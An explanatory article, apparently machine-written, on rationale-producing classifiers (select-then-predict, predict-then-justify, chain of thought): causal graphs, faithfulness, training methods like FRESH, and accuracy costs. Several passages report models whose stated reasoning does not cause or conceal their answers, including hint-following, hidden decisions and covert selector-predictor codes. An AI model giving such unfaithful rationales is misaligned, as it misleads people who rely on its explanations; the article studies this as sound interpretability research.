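# Select-then-predict and predict-then-justify models: when does a rationale cause the decision?

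## What are the two designs, and what would make a rationale a cause?

Select-then-predict and predict-then-justify are two ways of building an AI system that gives a rationale, meaning text offered as the reason for its output. An extractive rationale contains only words taken from the input, while a free-text rationale is new writing by the model. In a select-then-predict system, one module (the selector) picks the rationale, and another (the predictor) computes the output from the rationale alone. A predict-then-justify system computes its output and then produces a rationale for it. Researchers began building select-then-predict text classifiers in 2016, largely to show users which words a classification was based on. Whether a rationale causes the decision is now also a question for language models that write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer, and for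 reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write such text at length.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invented a film review that helps show the difference: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose one classifier of each design labels this review negative, and both display only the word "disappointed" as the rationale.

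In the select-then-predict classifier, the selector mₛ takes the whole review x as input and outputs a mask h, a row of ones and zeros with a one for each word it keeps. The predictor mₚ receives only the masked text h ⊙ x, which here contains only the word "disappointed", and outputs the label. The full system computes m(x) = mₚ(mₛ(x) ⊙ x). If the predictor receives "interesting" instead, the label will probably turn positive.

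In the predict-then-justify classifier, the predictor reads all thirteen words and outputs "negative". A selector then searches the review for words on which the same predictor would again output "negative", and "disappointed" passes that check. Jacovi and Goldberg propose this arrangement and call it predict-select-verify. Replacing the highlighted word now does not change the label, because the label existed before the search began. Someone who sees only the review, the label and the highlight cannot tell which classifier was used.

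### Four ways to connect input, rationale and output

A causal graph shows the difference precisely. It has a node for each variable, here the input X, the rationale R and the output Y. An arrow runs from one node to another if changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. R is causally upstream of Y if changing R alone can change Y.

| Design | Arrows | What overwriting R does to Y |
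|---|---|---|
| Select-then-predict | X→R→Y | Y depends on the new rationale alone |
| Predict-then-justify | X→Y→R, X→R | Nothing |
| Chain of thought | X→R→Y, X→Y | Anything from nothing to full control |
| One model emitting both | X→H→Y, H→R (H = shared internal states) | Nothing |

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, writes do(X=x) for overwriting a variable, meaning an intervention from outside that sets it to a chosen value. For a rationale, do(R=r) means that an experimenter replaces the rationale with the text r and lets everything downstream run as usual. This differs from observing r. When a predict-then-justify system gives "disappointed" as its rationale, the review's label is nearly always negative, so the rationale predicts the label well. But replacing a positive review's rationale with "disappointed" leaves the label positive.

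In the select-then-predict graph, all information from input to output must pass through the rationale. Formally, P(Y | X=x, do(R=r)) = P(Y | R=r) for every input x. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, base their guarantee of faithfulness on this property. Their predictor never receives the words the selector left out, so those words cannot enter its computation, however complex the predictor is.

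*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes predict-then-justify as drawing the output from p(y | x) and then drawing a rationale that depends on both x and y. Because the output is drawn first, intervening on the rationale cannot change it, so P(Y | X=x, do(R=r)) = P(Y | X=x).

In chain of thought, the input can affect the answer both directly and through the rationale. A language model generates each word from all the words before it, including the question, so the answer comes from p(y | x, r). The arrow X→Y is the direct path, meaning any route by which the input affects the output without passing through the rationale. The architecture does not determine how much influence takes each route. Sun gives the same formula for the older explain-then-predict systems, so writing the rationale first does not by itself create a bottleneck. Wang,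 Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define a faithful chain of thought as one for which p(y | x, r) reduces to p(y | r). They explain that training for this from the start is difficult because only the answer has a known correct value, many different chains could lead to it, and a model forced to answer from the chain alone may learn to write chains that just state the answer.

The last row of the table describes self-rationalising models, in which a single network produces both the output and a free-text rationale. R and Y then share a cause, so they can almost always agree without either affecting the other. The link may be even looser. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) note in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large network could learn to label inputs and imitate human rationales equally well without using shared information for the two tasks.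 A model that writes one word at a time must produce either the label or the rationale first, and whichever comes first can influence the other. Many real systems of this kind therefore behave partly like one of the other graphs.

Writing a rationale for a particular label and feeding the rationale to the predictor are separate choices, and a system can do both. The system in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) generates an explanation for each possible answer, conditioned on that answer. A classifier then scores the answers with their explanations attached, so the explanations are inputs to the final choice even though each was written to support a given answer.

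A missing arrow in these graphs is a guarantee. A drawn arrow is only a permission, and training may leave it idle. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, therefore worked out the graph by experiment for each pairing of model and task. They corrupted the written reasoning, for instance by replacing its digits at random, and in a separate run they kept the reasoning and planted a wrong answer in the instruction as a hint. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the results look like two different machines:

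| Accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo | Math word problems | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning, normal instruction | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 1.8% | 76.4% |
| Own reasoning, wrong hint in the instruction | 74.6% | 22.8% |

The model's answer followed its reasoning on word problems, but on addition it followed the instruction, and the written steps had little effect. Bao and colleagues describe a model that behaves in the second way as "explaining" a latent belief about the answer. Their conclusion about word problems needs some caution because the planted hint left the question in place, so the hint's lack of effect cannot rule out a direct path from the question to the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the experiments to reasoning models in *Correlation or Causation* and concluded that a language model's real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

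### Measuring the two routes by swapping

An invented example shows how to measure such a mixture. A chain-of-thought model writes a rationale for each film review, then labels the review positive or negative. An experimenter collects 100 pairs of reviews in which the model labelled review A negative and review B positive. The experimenter then reruns only the answering step, with the reviews and rationales recombined, and counts the positive answers.

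| | With the rationale written for A | With the rationale written for B |
|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Review B | 55 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Only the rationale changes along the top row, and 30 of the 100 answers flip. This gives an indirect effect of 0.30, the part of the review's influence that passes through the rationale. Only the review changes down the left-hand column, and 55 answers flip, so the direct effect is 0.55. Changing both flips all 100, for a total effect of 1.00. In a select-then-predict system, changing only the rationale would flip all 100 answers, and changing only the review would flip none. A predict-then-justify system would show the reverse.

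Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but language models are not linear. Here the two add up to 0.85, while the total effect is 1.00. If no pair flips under both of the single swaps, 15 pairs are left in which the model answers "positive" only when the review and the rationale both point that way, so neither swap alone changes the answer. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The reverse change here starts from review B with its own rationale, then replaces the review with review A and keeps B's rationale. Positive answers fall from 100 to 30, a direct effect of −0.70, so the total effect is 0.30 − (−0.70) = 1.00. There is therefore no single measure of how much of the answer came from the reasoning. Swapping the rationale flips 30 answers if one starts from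 the A reviews and 45 if one starts from the B reviews.

The result can also depend on which rationale is held fixed. The example holds R at the text the model itself wrote, which gives what Pearl calls a natural direct effect. Holding R at a text the experimenter chooses gives a controlled direct effect. Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, the untreated level, but has one if aspirin is held at some positive dose. Similarly, a model's decision might depend on the review only when an experimenter replaces a detailed rationale with an empty one. Wang and colleagues use both swaps to measure faithfulness, calling them the controlled indirect effect and the controlled direct effect. The first name departs from Pearl, who argues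 that indirect effects have no controlled version because holding variables constant can never block a direct arrow.

In actual models, estimates of the direct and indirect effects vary widely. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports natural effects for models that received a hint about the answer. The direct effect typically dominated when the hint was in metadata, but the indirect effect, which runs through the written reasoning, was generally larger when the hint was made of black squares. For one model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the written reasoning pulled the answer away from the hint while the direct path pulled it towards the hint.

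Checking whether the rationale and the output agree is much easier than swapping, but it is a poor substitute. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write out an intermediate structure, such as a step-by-step trace of a short program, and then state a result. They chose tasks in which the structure dictates the correct result, edited the structure while keeping the input the same, and checked whether the result changed to match. The largest model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode off, gave a result consistent with its own program trace in 74% of cases, but was consistent both before and after the edit in only 16%. The researchers suggest that models good at code can work out the result directly from the program and its input. When an external tool computed the result from the structure the model passed to it, most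 of the failures to follow the edit disappeared. That change brings the system close to the select-then-predict graph.

### Faithful, plausible, and two meanings of faithful

A swap test measures influence, but people who read rationales usually also want a true account of how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. A rationale is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A text generator that learns from human-written explanations and runs after the decision tends to produce plausible rationales, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the convincing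 rationale that comes with it for the model's actual grounds, when a clumsy rationale would have made the judge more cautious.

They argue that human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Raters who already understood how the model worked would not need the rationale, and raters who don't can judge only whether it sounds right. They also argue that the field should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs.

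Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, divide faithfulness further, into two kinds. A rationale has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the factors behind the prediction. It has causal faithfulness if the prediction also depends on it, which requires, at a minimum, that the model produce the rationale first. Predict-then-justify systems can therefore never have causal faithfulness, but they can have explanatory faithfulness. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 70B, answering first and explaining afterwards, had to judge the claim "The horses are scrawny" against a sentence about a carriage with four horses. It gave "neutral" a 75% probability. After the researchers inserted the word "joyous" before "horses", the probability of "contradiction" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%, and the new explanation was that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny.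 The reasoning is weak, but the explanation correctly identifies the word that changed the prediction, although it came too late to have caused the change.

A decision can also depend on a rationale that doesn't accurately explain it. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model may start to use words differently from human readers, through drift or training pressure, so that the model relies on the text but readers take it to mean something else.

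### Upstream of the output, downstream of a decision

A rationale can also cause the output and still mislead in a plainer way, which the film review was written to show. Suppose the developers of the select-then-predict classifier trained its selector to imitate human annotators' highlights. Suppose also that in the training data "Iran" goes with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, because "disappointed" also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". Annotators would avoid citing a country's name as grounds for a bad review. The selector reads the whole review, so it can infer "negative" from "Iran" and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" then turns the label positive, although the predictor never sees either word. The designers describe the model as select-predict, but it has become what Jacovi and Goldberg call "predict-select-predict".

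Such a system makes a hidden decision D before it produces the rationale, so its graph is X→D→R→Y. The bottleneck is intact, and the swap test still gives its perfect result of 100 flips and none, because the predictor used only the word "disappointed".

The review is fictional, but the same thing can happen in ordinary designs. In the system of Jain and colleagues, a model trained to predict the label from the full text produces the scores that determine which words to keep. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model that has to write a free-text rationale before any label exists must first predict a label implicitly, since it would otherwise have nothing in particular to justify. With a chain of thought, the hidden decision D can also affect the answer along the direct path. In each of these systems, a rationale can be upstream of the output, in that overwriting it changes the answer,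 and still result from an earlier decision whose grounds it leaves out.

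## How does a select-then-predict system work?

Most select-then-predict systems follow a design from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which tested it on beer reviews. Reviewers had given each beer separate star ratings for features such as appearance, smell and palate. The system had to predict a rating from the text and show the words behind it. For a five-star appearance rating, for example, it should show "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data contained only reviews and ratings, with no human highlights, so the system had to learn which words were useful.

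### From review to rating

The system processes a review x in three steps:

1. The selector reads the whole review, forwards and backwards, and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. The system draws a one or a zero for each word according to its probability. The results form the mask h.
3. The predictor, a separate network, reads only the words with a one and outputs a rating, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

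In the simplest version, the selector reads the review and then makes each draw independently, so the probability of a mask, p(h | x), is the product of the probabilities for the separate words. This selector cannot coordinate its choices, for instance to keep a phrase together or to avoid picking the same word twice. Lei and colleagues also built a version in which each draw depends on the earlier ones. It learned faster but ended up with similar results.

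Training has to make the ratings accurate and the rationales short and coherent. The cost of a mask combines these aims:

cost(h, x, y) = (mₚ(h ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ hₜ + λ₂ Σ |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|

The squared error compares the predicted rating with the true rating y. The λ₁ term adds a penalty for every selected word, and the λ₂ term adds one for every switch between selected and unselected text, so scattered words are penalised more than a phrase. Because the mask h is drawn at random from p(h | x), training adjusts both modules to minimise the expectation E[cost(h, x, y)], summed over all the training reviews.

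Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 for the beer reviews, and λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalties for a review of 145 words, about the average length, are as follows:

| Selection | Length penalty | Scatter penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One six-word phrase | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0030 |
| Six isolated words | 0.0018 | 0.0072 | 0.0090 |
| All 145 words | 0.0435 | 0 | 0.0435 |

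Selecting the phrase is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.0030 compared with selecting nothing. A prediction that is off by just over a quarter of a star has a squared error of about that size. The right weights depend on the task. Lei and colleagues used values of λ₁ roughly forty times larger for finding similar questions on a technical forum.

They also had to choose the training reviews carefully. Ratings for different features of a beer tend to rise and fall together, so a selector could pick words about taste and the model could still predict the appearance rating quite well. For each feature, they kept only 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings diverged more. After this filtering, 80% to 96% of the selected words, depending on the feature, came from sentences about that feature.

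### Getting a gradient past the mask

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A mask of ones and zeros interrupts this calculation. Suppose the system rounds probabilities instead of sampling, and a small change in the selector's weights raises a word's probability from 0.62 to 0.63. Both values round to one, so the predictor receives the same text and the loss does not change. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) describes the rounded mask as a piecewise constant function of the selector's weights. Its gradient is zero except where a word enters or leaves the rationale, and is undefined there.

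Sampling solves part of the problem, because the expected loss changes smoothly with the probabilities. But computing it exactly would require running the predictor on every possible mask, and a 145-word review has 2¹⁴⁵ (about 4 × 10⁴³) masks.

Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks, using a method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. It relies on the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that sampling can estimate:

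∇E[cost] = E[cost × ∇log p(h | x)]

The right-hand side needs only sampled masks and their costs, so the selector can learn without any gradient passing through the mask. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a single word has a selection probability of 0.5, and the cost is 0.010 with the word and 0.014 without it. The true derivative of the expected cost with respect to the probability is 0.010 − 0.014 = −0.004. REINFORCE gives 0.010/0.5 = 0.020 if the word is sampled and −0.014/0.5 = −0.028 if it is not. These average to −0.004, but the first has the wrong sign and both are at least five times too large in magnitude.

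Subtracting a baseline of 0.012 from both costs would make both estimates exactly −0.004. Lei and colleagues suggest variance-reduction techniques to steady the training. In a full review, however, a single cost is the feedback for all 145 draws, so a useful word can lose probability because of the useless words drawn with it.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the yes-or-no draw with a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1 but often lands exactly on 0 or 1. The selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, for each word. The system then draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes the gate h:

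- k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which is a draw from a Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1;
- t = −0.1 + 1.2k, which stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1;
- h = t, except that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

With a = b = 0.5, values of u of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gates of 0, 0.575 and 1. About 16% of draws give a gate of exactly 0, and 21% give exactly 1. All the randomness is in u, which does not depend on the selector, so gradients can pass from the loss back to a and b, as in an ordinary network layer, when a gate is strictly between 0 and 1. The expected number of open gates has an exact formula. A developer can set a target, such as 10% of the words, and training adjusts the weight of the penalty to reach it.

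The relaxation makes the rationale slightly less clear-cut. When a word's gate is most likely to fall between 0 and 1, the trained system uses a fractional value, so the predictor may receive that word at, say, 40% of its normal strength. A display that marks words only as selected or unselected would not show this.

### Why joint training collapses

Smoother gradients did not make training reliable. When Jain and colleagues rebuilt both systems, each tended to select either all of the text or none of it, so they had to impose a fixed rationale length to make comparisons possible. Bastings and colleagues report that adding a target selection rate to the original yes-or-no design made it unstable, and that the selector sometimes chose every word.

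The penalties help explain why training drifts toward selecting either nothing or everything. Early on the predictor is poor, so adding a word does little to reduce the error, while removing one always lowers the length penalty by λ₁. The selector therefore learns to choose nothing if the length penalty is too strong, and it can pass on the whole text if the penalty is too weak. Raising the scatter penalty does not help, because it is zero at both extremes. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) found that increasing the scatter penalty quickly led to one extreme or the other.

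Joint training can also settle on a rationale of reasonable length that contains the wrong words. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this interlocking and illustrates it with a text of two sentences, of which sentence 1 is the more informative. The loss depends on which sentence the selector picks and which one the predictor has learned to read:

| Loss | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
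|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1. But if the selector starts with sentence 2, the predictor learns to read only that sentence, and the loss settles at 2. Picking sentence 1 just 1% of the time would then raise the average loss to 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08, so training moves the selector back to sentence 2. Retraining the predictor when the selector picks each sentence half the time would not help either. The better of the two predictors would have an average loss of 6, so the loss would have to rise above 2 before it could fall to 1.

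The paper proves that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a linear function of the selection probabilities. If the best predictor is chosen for each set of probabilities, the loss is the minimum of these functions. That minimum is always concave, so it can have low points at several corners, and even an exact gradient can lead to the wrong one. Developers have tried many remedies, including different learning rates for the two modules and, as *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes, a text encoder that the selector and predictor share.

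### FRESH

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), trains the parts one after another:

1. Train a support model on the full texts and their labels, as an ordinary classifier.
2. Use the support model to score the importance of each word. Jain and colleagues tested two kinds of score: attention weights, which measure how heavily one of the model's layers draws on each word, and gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to it.
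3. Keep either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total score.
4. Train a new predictor on these snippets and the true labels, without ever showing it the full texts.

For a new text, the support model scores the words, the same rule cuts out a snippet, and the predictor classifies the snippet. Jain and colleagues set the snippet length, k, to between 10% and 30% of the text, based on the length of human highlights where a dataset had them. A developer can also train a separate extractor to imitate the choices made in step 3. The extractor did not improve results by itself, but adding human highlights to its training helped a little on one of two datasets.

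In the film review about Iran, the rule in step 3 affects which words are kept. Suppose the support model gives "disappointed" a score of 0.25, "interesting" 0.20, "Iran" 0.15, "short" 0.12 and "only" 0.08, with lower scores for everything else. If k is 3, keeping the top words gives "interesting", "Iran" and "disappointed", while the span with the highest total is "Iran, only disappointed", at 0.48. In the experiments, separate words led to slightly better predictions, but people found spans easier to read. On passages from a reading-comprehension dataset, they rated the readability of FRESH's spans at 3.7 out of 5, against 2.5 for separate words.

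Separate training also gave much more consistent results. On single sentences from film reviews, the jointly trained design of Lei and colleagues had F1 scores (a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1) from 0.49 to 0.83 across five random seeds. FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well joint training works. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the older systems with BERT, a large pretrained language model, in place of the original small recurrent networks. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, later found that this change makes joint training worse. On beer aroma, the overlap between the selected words and human highlights fell from an F1 of 41.8 with a small recurrent network to 32.0 with BERT.

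### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

The importance scores in FRESH can poorly describe how the support model works without making the snippet less faithful, because the support model does not make the final decision. Attention weights may well have this problem, since by the later layers each word's vector also contains information from its neighbours. If the scores were random, the snippets would be random too and the new predictor would probably be inaccurate, but its output would still depend only on the snippet.

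"Faithful by construction" means that, once the mask is fixed, changing the unselected words cannot change the output. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion." But the selector still reads every word, so changing an unselected word can change the selection and thereby the output. The paper's description of unselected words as making no contribution to the prediction is therefore too strong for the system as a whole.

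Whether the predictor uses only the selected words also depends on where the mask is applied. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) replaces the vectors of unselected words with zeros before the predictor's layers combine information across words. If the mask came after those layers, the vectors of the selected words could already contain information from the rest of the text.

Jain and colleagues concede that FRESH does not explain why it selected a particular snippet or how the predictor uses it. If the snippet is "Iran, only disappointed", the user knows that the predictor received those three words, but not whether "Iran" or "disappointed" led it to classify the review as negative. The user also can't learn why the support model gave "Iran" a high score.

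Longer rationales make it harder to know how the predictor used them. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) describes a model that classifies each sentence of a document on its own, which avoids both sampling and a separate selector. During training, the sentences on which the model is most confident count most towards the loss. At test time, the model takes its answer from the single sentence on which it is most confident. The other sentences cannot affect how the model classifies the chosen one, but Glockner and colleagues point out that this does not show whether all the information in that sentence mattered.

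### Training methods in 2025 and 2026

Ruggeri and Signorelli object that FRESH relies on hand-chosen scoring rules and that, because its parts are trained separately, the selector can't learn from the predictor. Their recent system, GenSPP, uses a genetic algorithm to search for a selector. It creates a population of selectors, trains a new predictor for each one while keeping that selector fixed, and scores each pair on how well it classifies and on the quality of its highlights. It then mixes the weights of the better selectors, adds random changes and repeats. The search needs only a score, so it works even though the mask has no gradients, but it has to train a predictor for every candidate selector.

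Yuan and colleagues try to make joint training work with large pretrained models. They trace the poor results with BERT to its final layers, where the vectors of different words become so similar that a selector can hardly tell them apart. Their method uses the earlier layers to select words, discarding some at each of several stages, and the later layers to predict. During training only, the predictor also trains on the full text, which keeps it from adapting too closely to bad early rationales. On beer aroma, this doubled the overlap with human highlights, from 32.0 to 64.0. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) argues that the training objective itself gives a weak signal for completing the rationale, because once the selector has found most of the relevant words, adding the rest barely reduces the prediction error. The paper instead uses the size of the internal vector that the network computes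 from the selected words.

Dai and Goebel's method, REKD (Rationale Extraction with Knowledge Distillation), takes its guidance from a larger select-then-predict model. They describe joint training as a "chicken and egg" problem: the selector needs a good predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. Smaller models suffer more from this. REKD therefore trains a small student to match a larger teacher's selection probabilities for each word, as well as its predictions. The student's loss is

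L = α L_RE + (1 − α) L_KD

where L_RE is the student's own select-then-predict loss, L_KD measures its distance from the teacher, and α sets the balance. A temperature that falls from 5 to 0.1 during training controls how sharp the selections are. If the selector scores "keep" two points above "drop", the probability of keeping the word is about 60% at a temperature of 5 and almost 100% at 0.1, leaving aside the random noise that the method adds. The student thus learns the teacher's broad preferences first and its firm choices later.

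Dai and Goebel note that FRESH resembles the case α = 0, in which the student learns only from outside guidance. On film reviews, with 10% of the words selected, REKD raised the smallest student's accuracy from 86.3% to 89.2%. The teacher is not used after training, so the student keeps the bottleneck and its guarantee. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that the selector and predictor could still learn a covert code, though they expect the teacher's guidance to make this harder. Distillation also does not explain why the teacher chose the words the student learns to select.

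Brinner and Zarrieß replace the two modules with a single model that reads the full text, outputs the label and gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 for each class. To train the mask values, they create two blended copies of the text. In the first copy, a word with a mask value of 0.8 keeps 80% of its own vector, and blank padding makes up the rest. In the second, it keeps only 20%. The same model classifies both copies, and the loss is lower when the first copy yields the correct class and the second does not. This involves no sampling, so gradients can flow through the whole process. The blended copies train only the masks, while the classifier learns from unaltered texts.

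Brinner and Zarrieß solve the training problem by removing the bottleneck, so the classifier predicts the label from the full text. They write that their rationales explain the classification "instead of dictating it". Overwriting the mask would not change the label, so faithfulness is not guaranteed by construction. They have to test it by experiment, for example by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. The advantage is that the classifier never has to work from a fragment, and on both of their datasets it performed at least as well as an ordinary one.

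## How much accuracy does selecting first cost?

A predictor that reads only part of a text usually makes more mistakes than one that reads all of it. Jain and colleagues measured the difference on five datasets, using BERT in every system. These are their F1 scores, with the best variant of each method:

| Dataset | Average length | Share kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
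|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 17 words | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AGNews (topics of news items) | 30 words | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts of clinical trials) | 349 words | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movies (whole film reviews) | 728 words | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | no result | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 297 words | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

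FRESH lost between one and nine points. The comparison slightly favours FRESH, because the table reports the best of four FRESH variants but the better of only two for each older method.

A small drop in score can mean a large proportional increase in errors if the full-text model is nearly always right. On SST, the error (1 − F1) rises from 0.10 to 0.19, an increase of 90%. A one-point drop raises the error by 20% on Movies, from 0.05 to 0.06, but by only 3% on MultiRC, from 0.32 to 0.33. These percentages are rough, since 1 − F1 is not exactly the share of wrong answers. The Movies test set also has only 199 reviews, so one point there is about two reviews.

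### Checking a published table of error increases

Jacovi and Goldberg published error increases of this kind as part of their case against select-then-predict. People can highlight the reasons for a decision without deciding any worse, they argue, so users may not expect a model to lose accuracy by doing so. Half of their 14 figures for these five datasets follow from the F1 scores above, and half do not:

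| Increase in error | Lei: from F1 | Lei: published | Bastings: from F1 | Bastings: published | FRESH: from F1 | FRESH: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 160% | 22.65% | 300% | 3.31% | 90% | 90.0% |
| AGNews | 33% | 33.33% | 283% | 199.02% | 50% | 50.0% |
| Evidence Inference | 74% | 36.59% | 85% | 85.19% | 19% | 9.76% |
| Movies | 160% | 160.0% | – | – | 20% | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | 13% | 31.43% | 75% | 75.0% | 3% | 0.0% |

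Some of the mismatches probably come from different full-text baselines. On Evidence Inference, 9.76% is 4/41 and 36.59% is 15/41, so both figures would fit a full-text error of 0.41 instead of 0.27. The published figure for Bastings and colleagues in the same row does fit 0.27. On MultiRC, 31.43% is 11/35, which suggests a baseline error of 0.35 instead of 0.32.

Jacovi and Goldberg used previously reported numbers where they could and ran the remaining experiments themselves. They warn that architectures differ across their table, so it does not show that any method is better than another. On SST, for example, the method of Bastings and colleagues adds 3% to the error in the published table, but 300% in the BERT version that Jain and colleagues built.

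### Lost information and poor fit

Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, split the predictor's loss into two parts. With Y as the true label, Ŷ as the prediction and R as the rationale, the cross-entropy that training minimises is

H_c(Y, Ŷ | R) = H(Y | R) + D_KL(P(Y | R) ‖ P(Ŷ | R))

The first term, H(Y | R), is the uncertainty about the label that remains even for a perfect reader of the rationale R. The second measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from that reader's. A full-text classifier has the same two terms, with the whole input X in place of R. Since the selector computes R from X, the rationale cannot hold more information about the label than the full text does, so H(Y | R) is at least as large as H(Y | X). A select-then-predict model sometimes still beats a full-text one because the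 shorter input can be easier to learn from, which reduces the second term.

Rationale length affects the first term most directly. Dai and Goebel tested a selector that picks square patches of each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the target share of the image selected from 5% to 75%. Accuracy generally fell as the share shrank, and fell faster for smaller models.

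How much accuracy a model loses by predicting from a short rationale depends on how the evidence is distributed in the text. Film reviewers tend to repeat their opinion, so many different passages would reveal it. In SST, 20% of a sentence is three or four words, which may not include both an adjective and the "not" in front of it. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the loss of accuracy to the selector summarising the text imperfectly. They add that summaries may not suit some tasks at all, such as natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

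The choice of words can matter as much as their number. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran FRESH on SST with the same 20% limit. Using attention weights as importance scores, they got an F1 of 81.1, almost exactly the earlier result. When they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, F1 rose to 87.7, compared with 90.1 for the full text. This reduced the increase in error from about 90% to 24%, so most of the loss in F1 on SST came from a poor scoring rule rather than the length limit.

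Joint training can also raise the second term. In an experiment on beer reviews, Liu and colleagues found that the selector's choices soon became nearly fixed, changing by only about two words per text between training steps after about 100 passes through the data. The predictor's accuracy kept rising on the training reviews but not on held-out ones. On some hotel-review datasets, a trained predictor was less accurate on human-highlighted words than on the selector's own choices, presumably because it had never learned to predict from other selections.

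Training the predictor on random selections did not solve this, because about 82% of the words in a beer review have nothing to do with the beer's appearance, the feature in question. Liu and colleagues instead replaced about 30% of the selected words with random unselected ones during training. This raised accuracy on beer palate from 75.0% to 83.9%, with roughly 15% of the words selected in both cases.

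### People in the predictor's place

Jain and colleagues also replaced the predictor with people. They showed crowdworkers only the rationales from 100 test examples each of Movies and MultiRC, and used the majority answer of three workers per example. On MultiRC, the workers judged whether a proposed answer to a question was correct.

| Text shown | Accuracy on Movies | Accuracy on MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
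| Human-annotated rationale | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| FRESH, unbroken span | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| FRESH, separate words | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Lei and colleagues, better variant | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Random span | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Random separate words | 0.65 | 0.58 |

People classified texts from FRESH's spans about as accurately as the trained predictor did, which suggests that the predictor was not what limited accuracy. On Movies, people classified 84% of reviews correctly even from a random span. This helps explain why selecting first lowers accuracy so little there.

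On MultiRC, FRESH increased error by only 3%, even though its spans helped people only slightly more than random ones did. People were also no more confident in their answers (2.78 against 2.85 on a four-point scale). Human annotators marked 18% of each passage on average, close to FRESH's 20%, and accuracy with their selections was 0.87. A rationale of that length can hold the evidence, but FRESH mostly did not find it. The increase in error was small because the full-text model, at 0.68, was not using the evidence well either. MultiRC questions often require evidence from several sentences, which a single unbroken span can easily miss.

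### Outside the training domain

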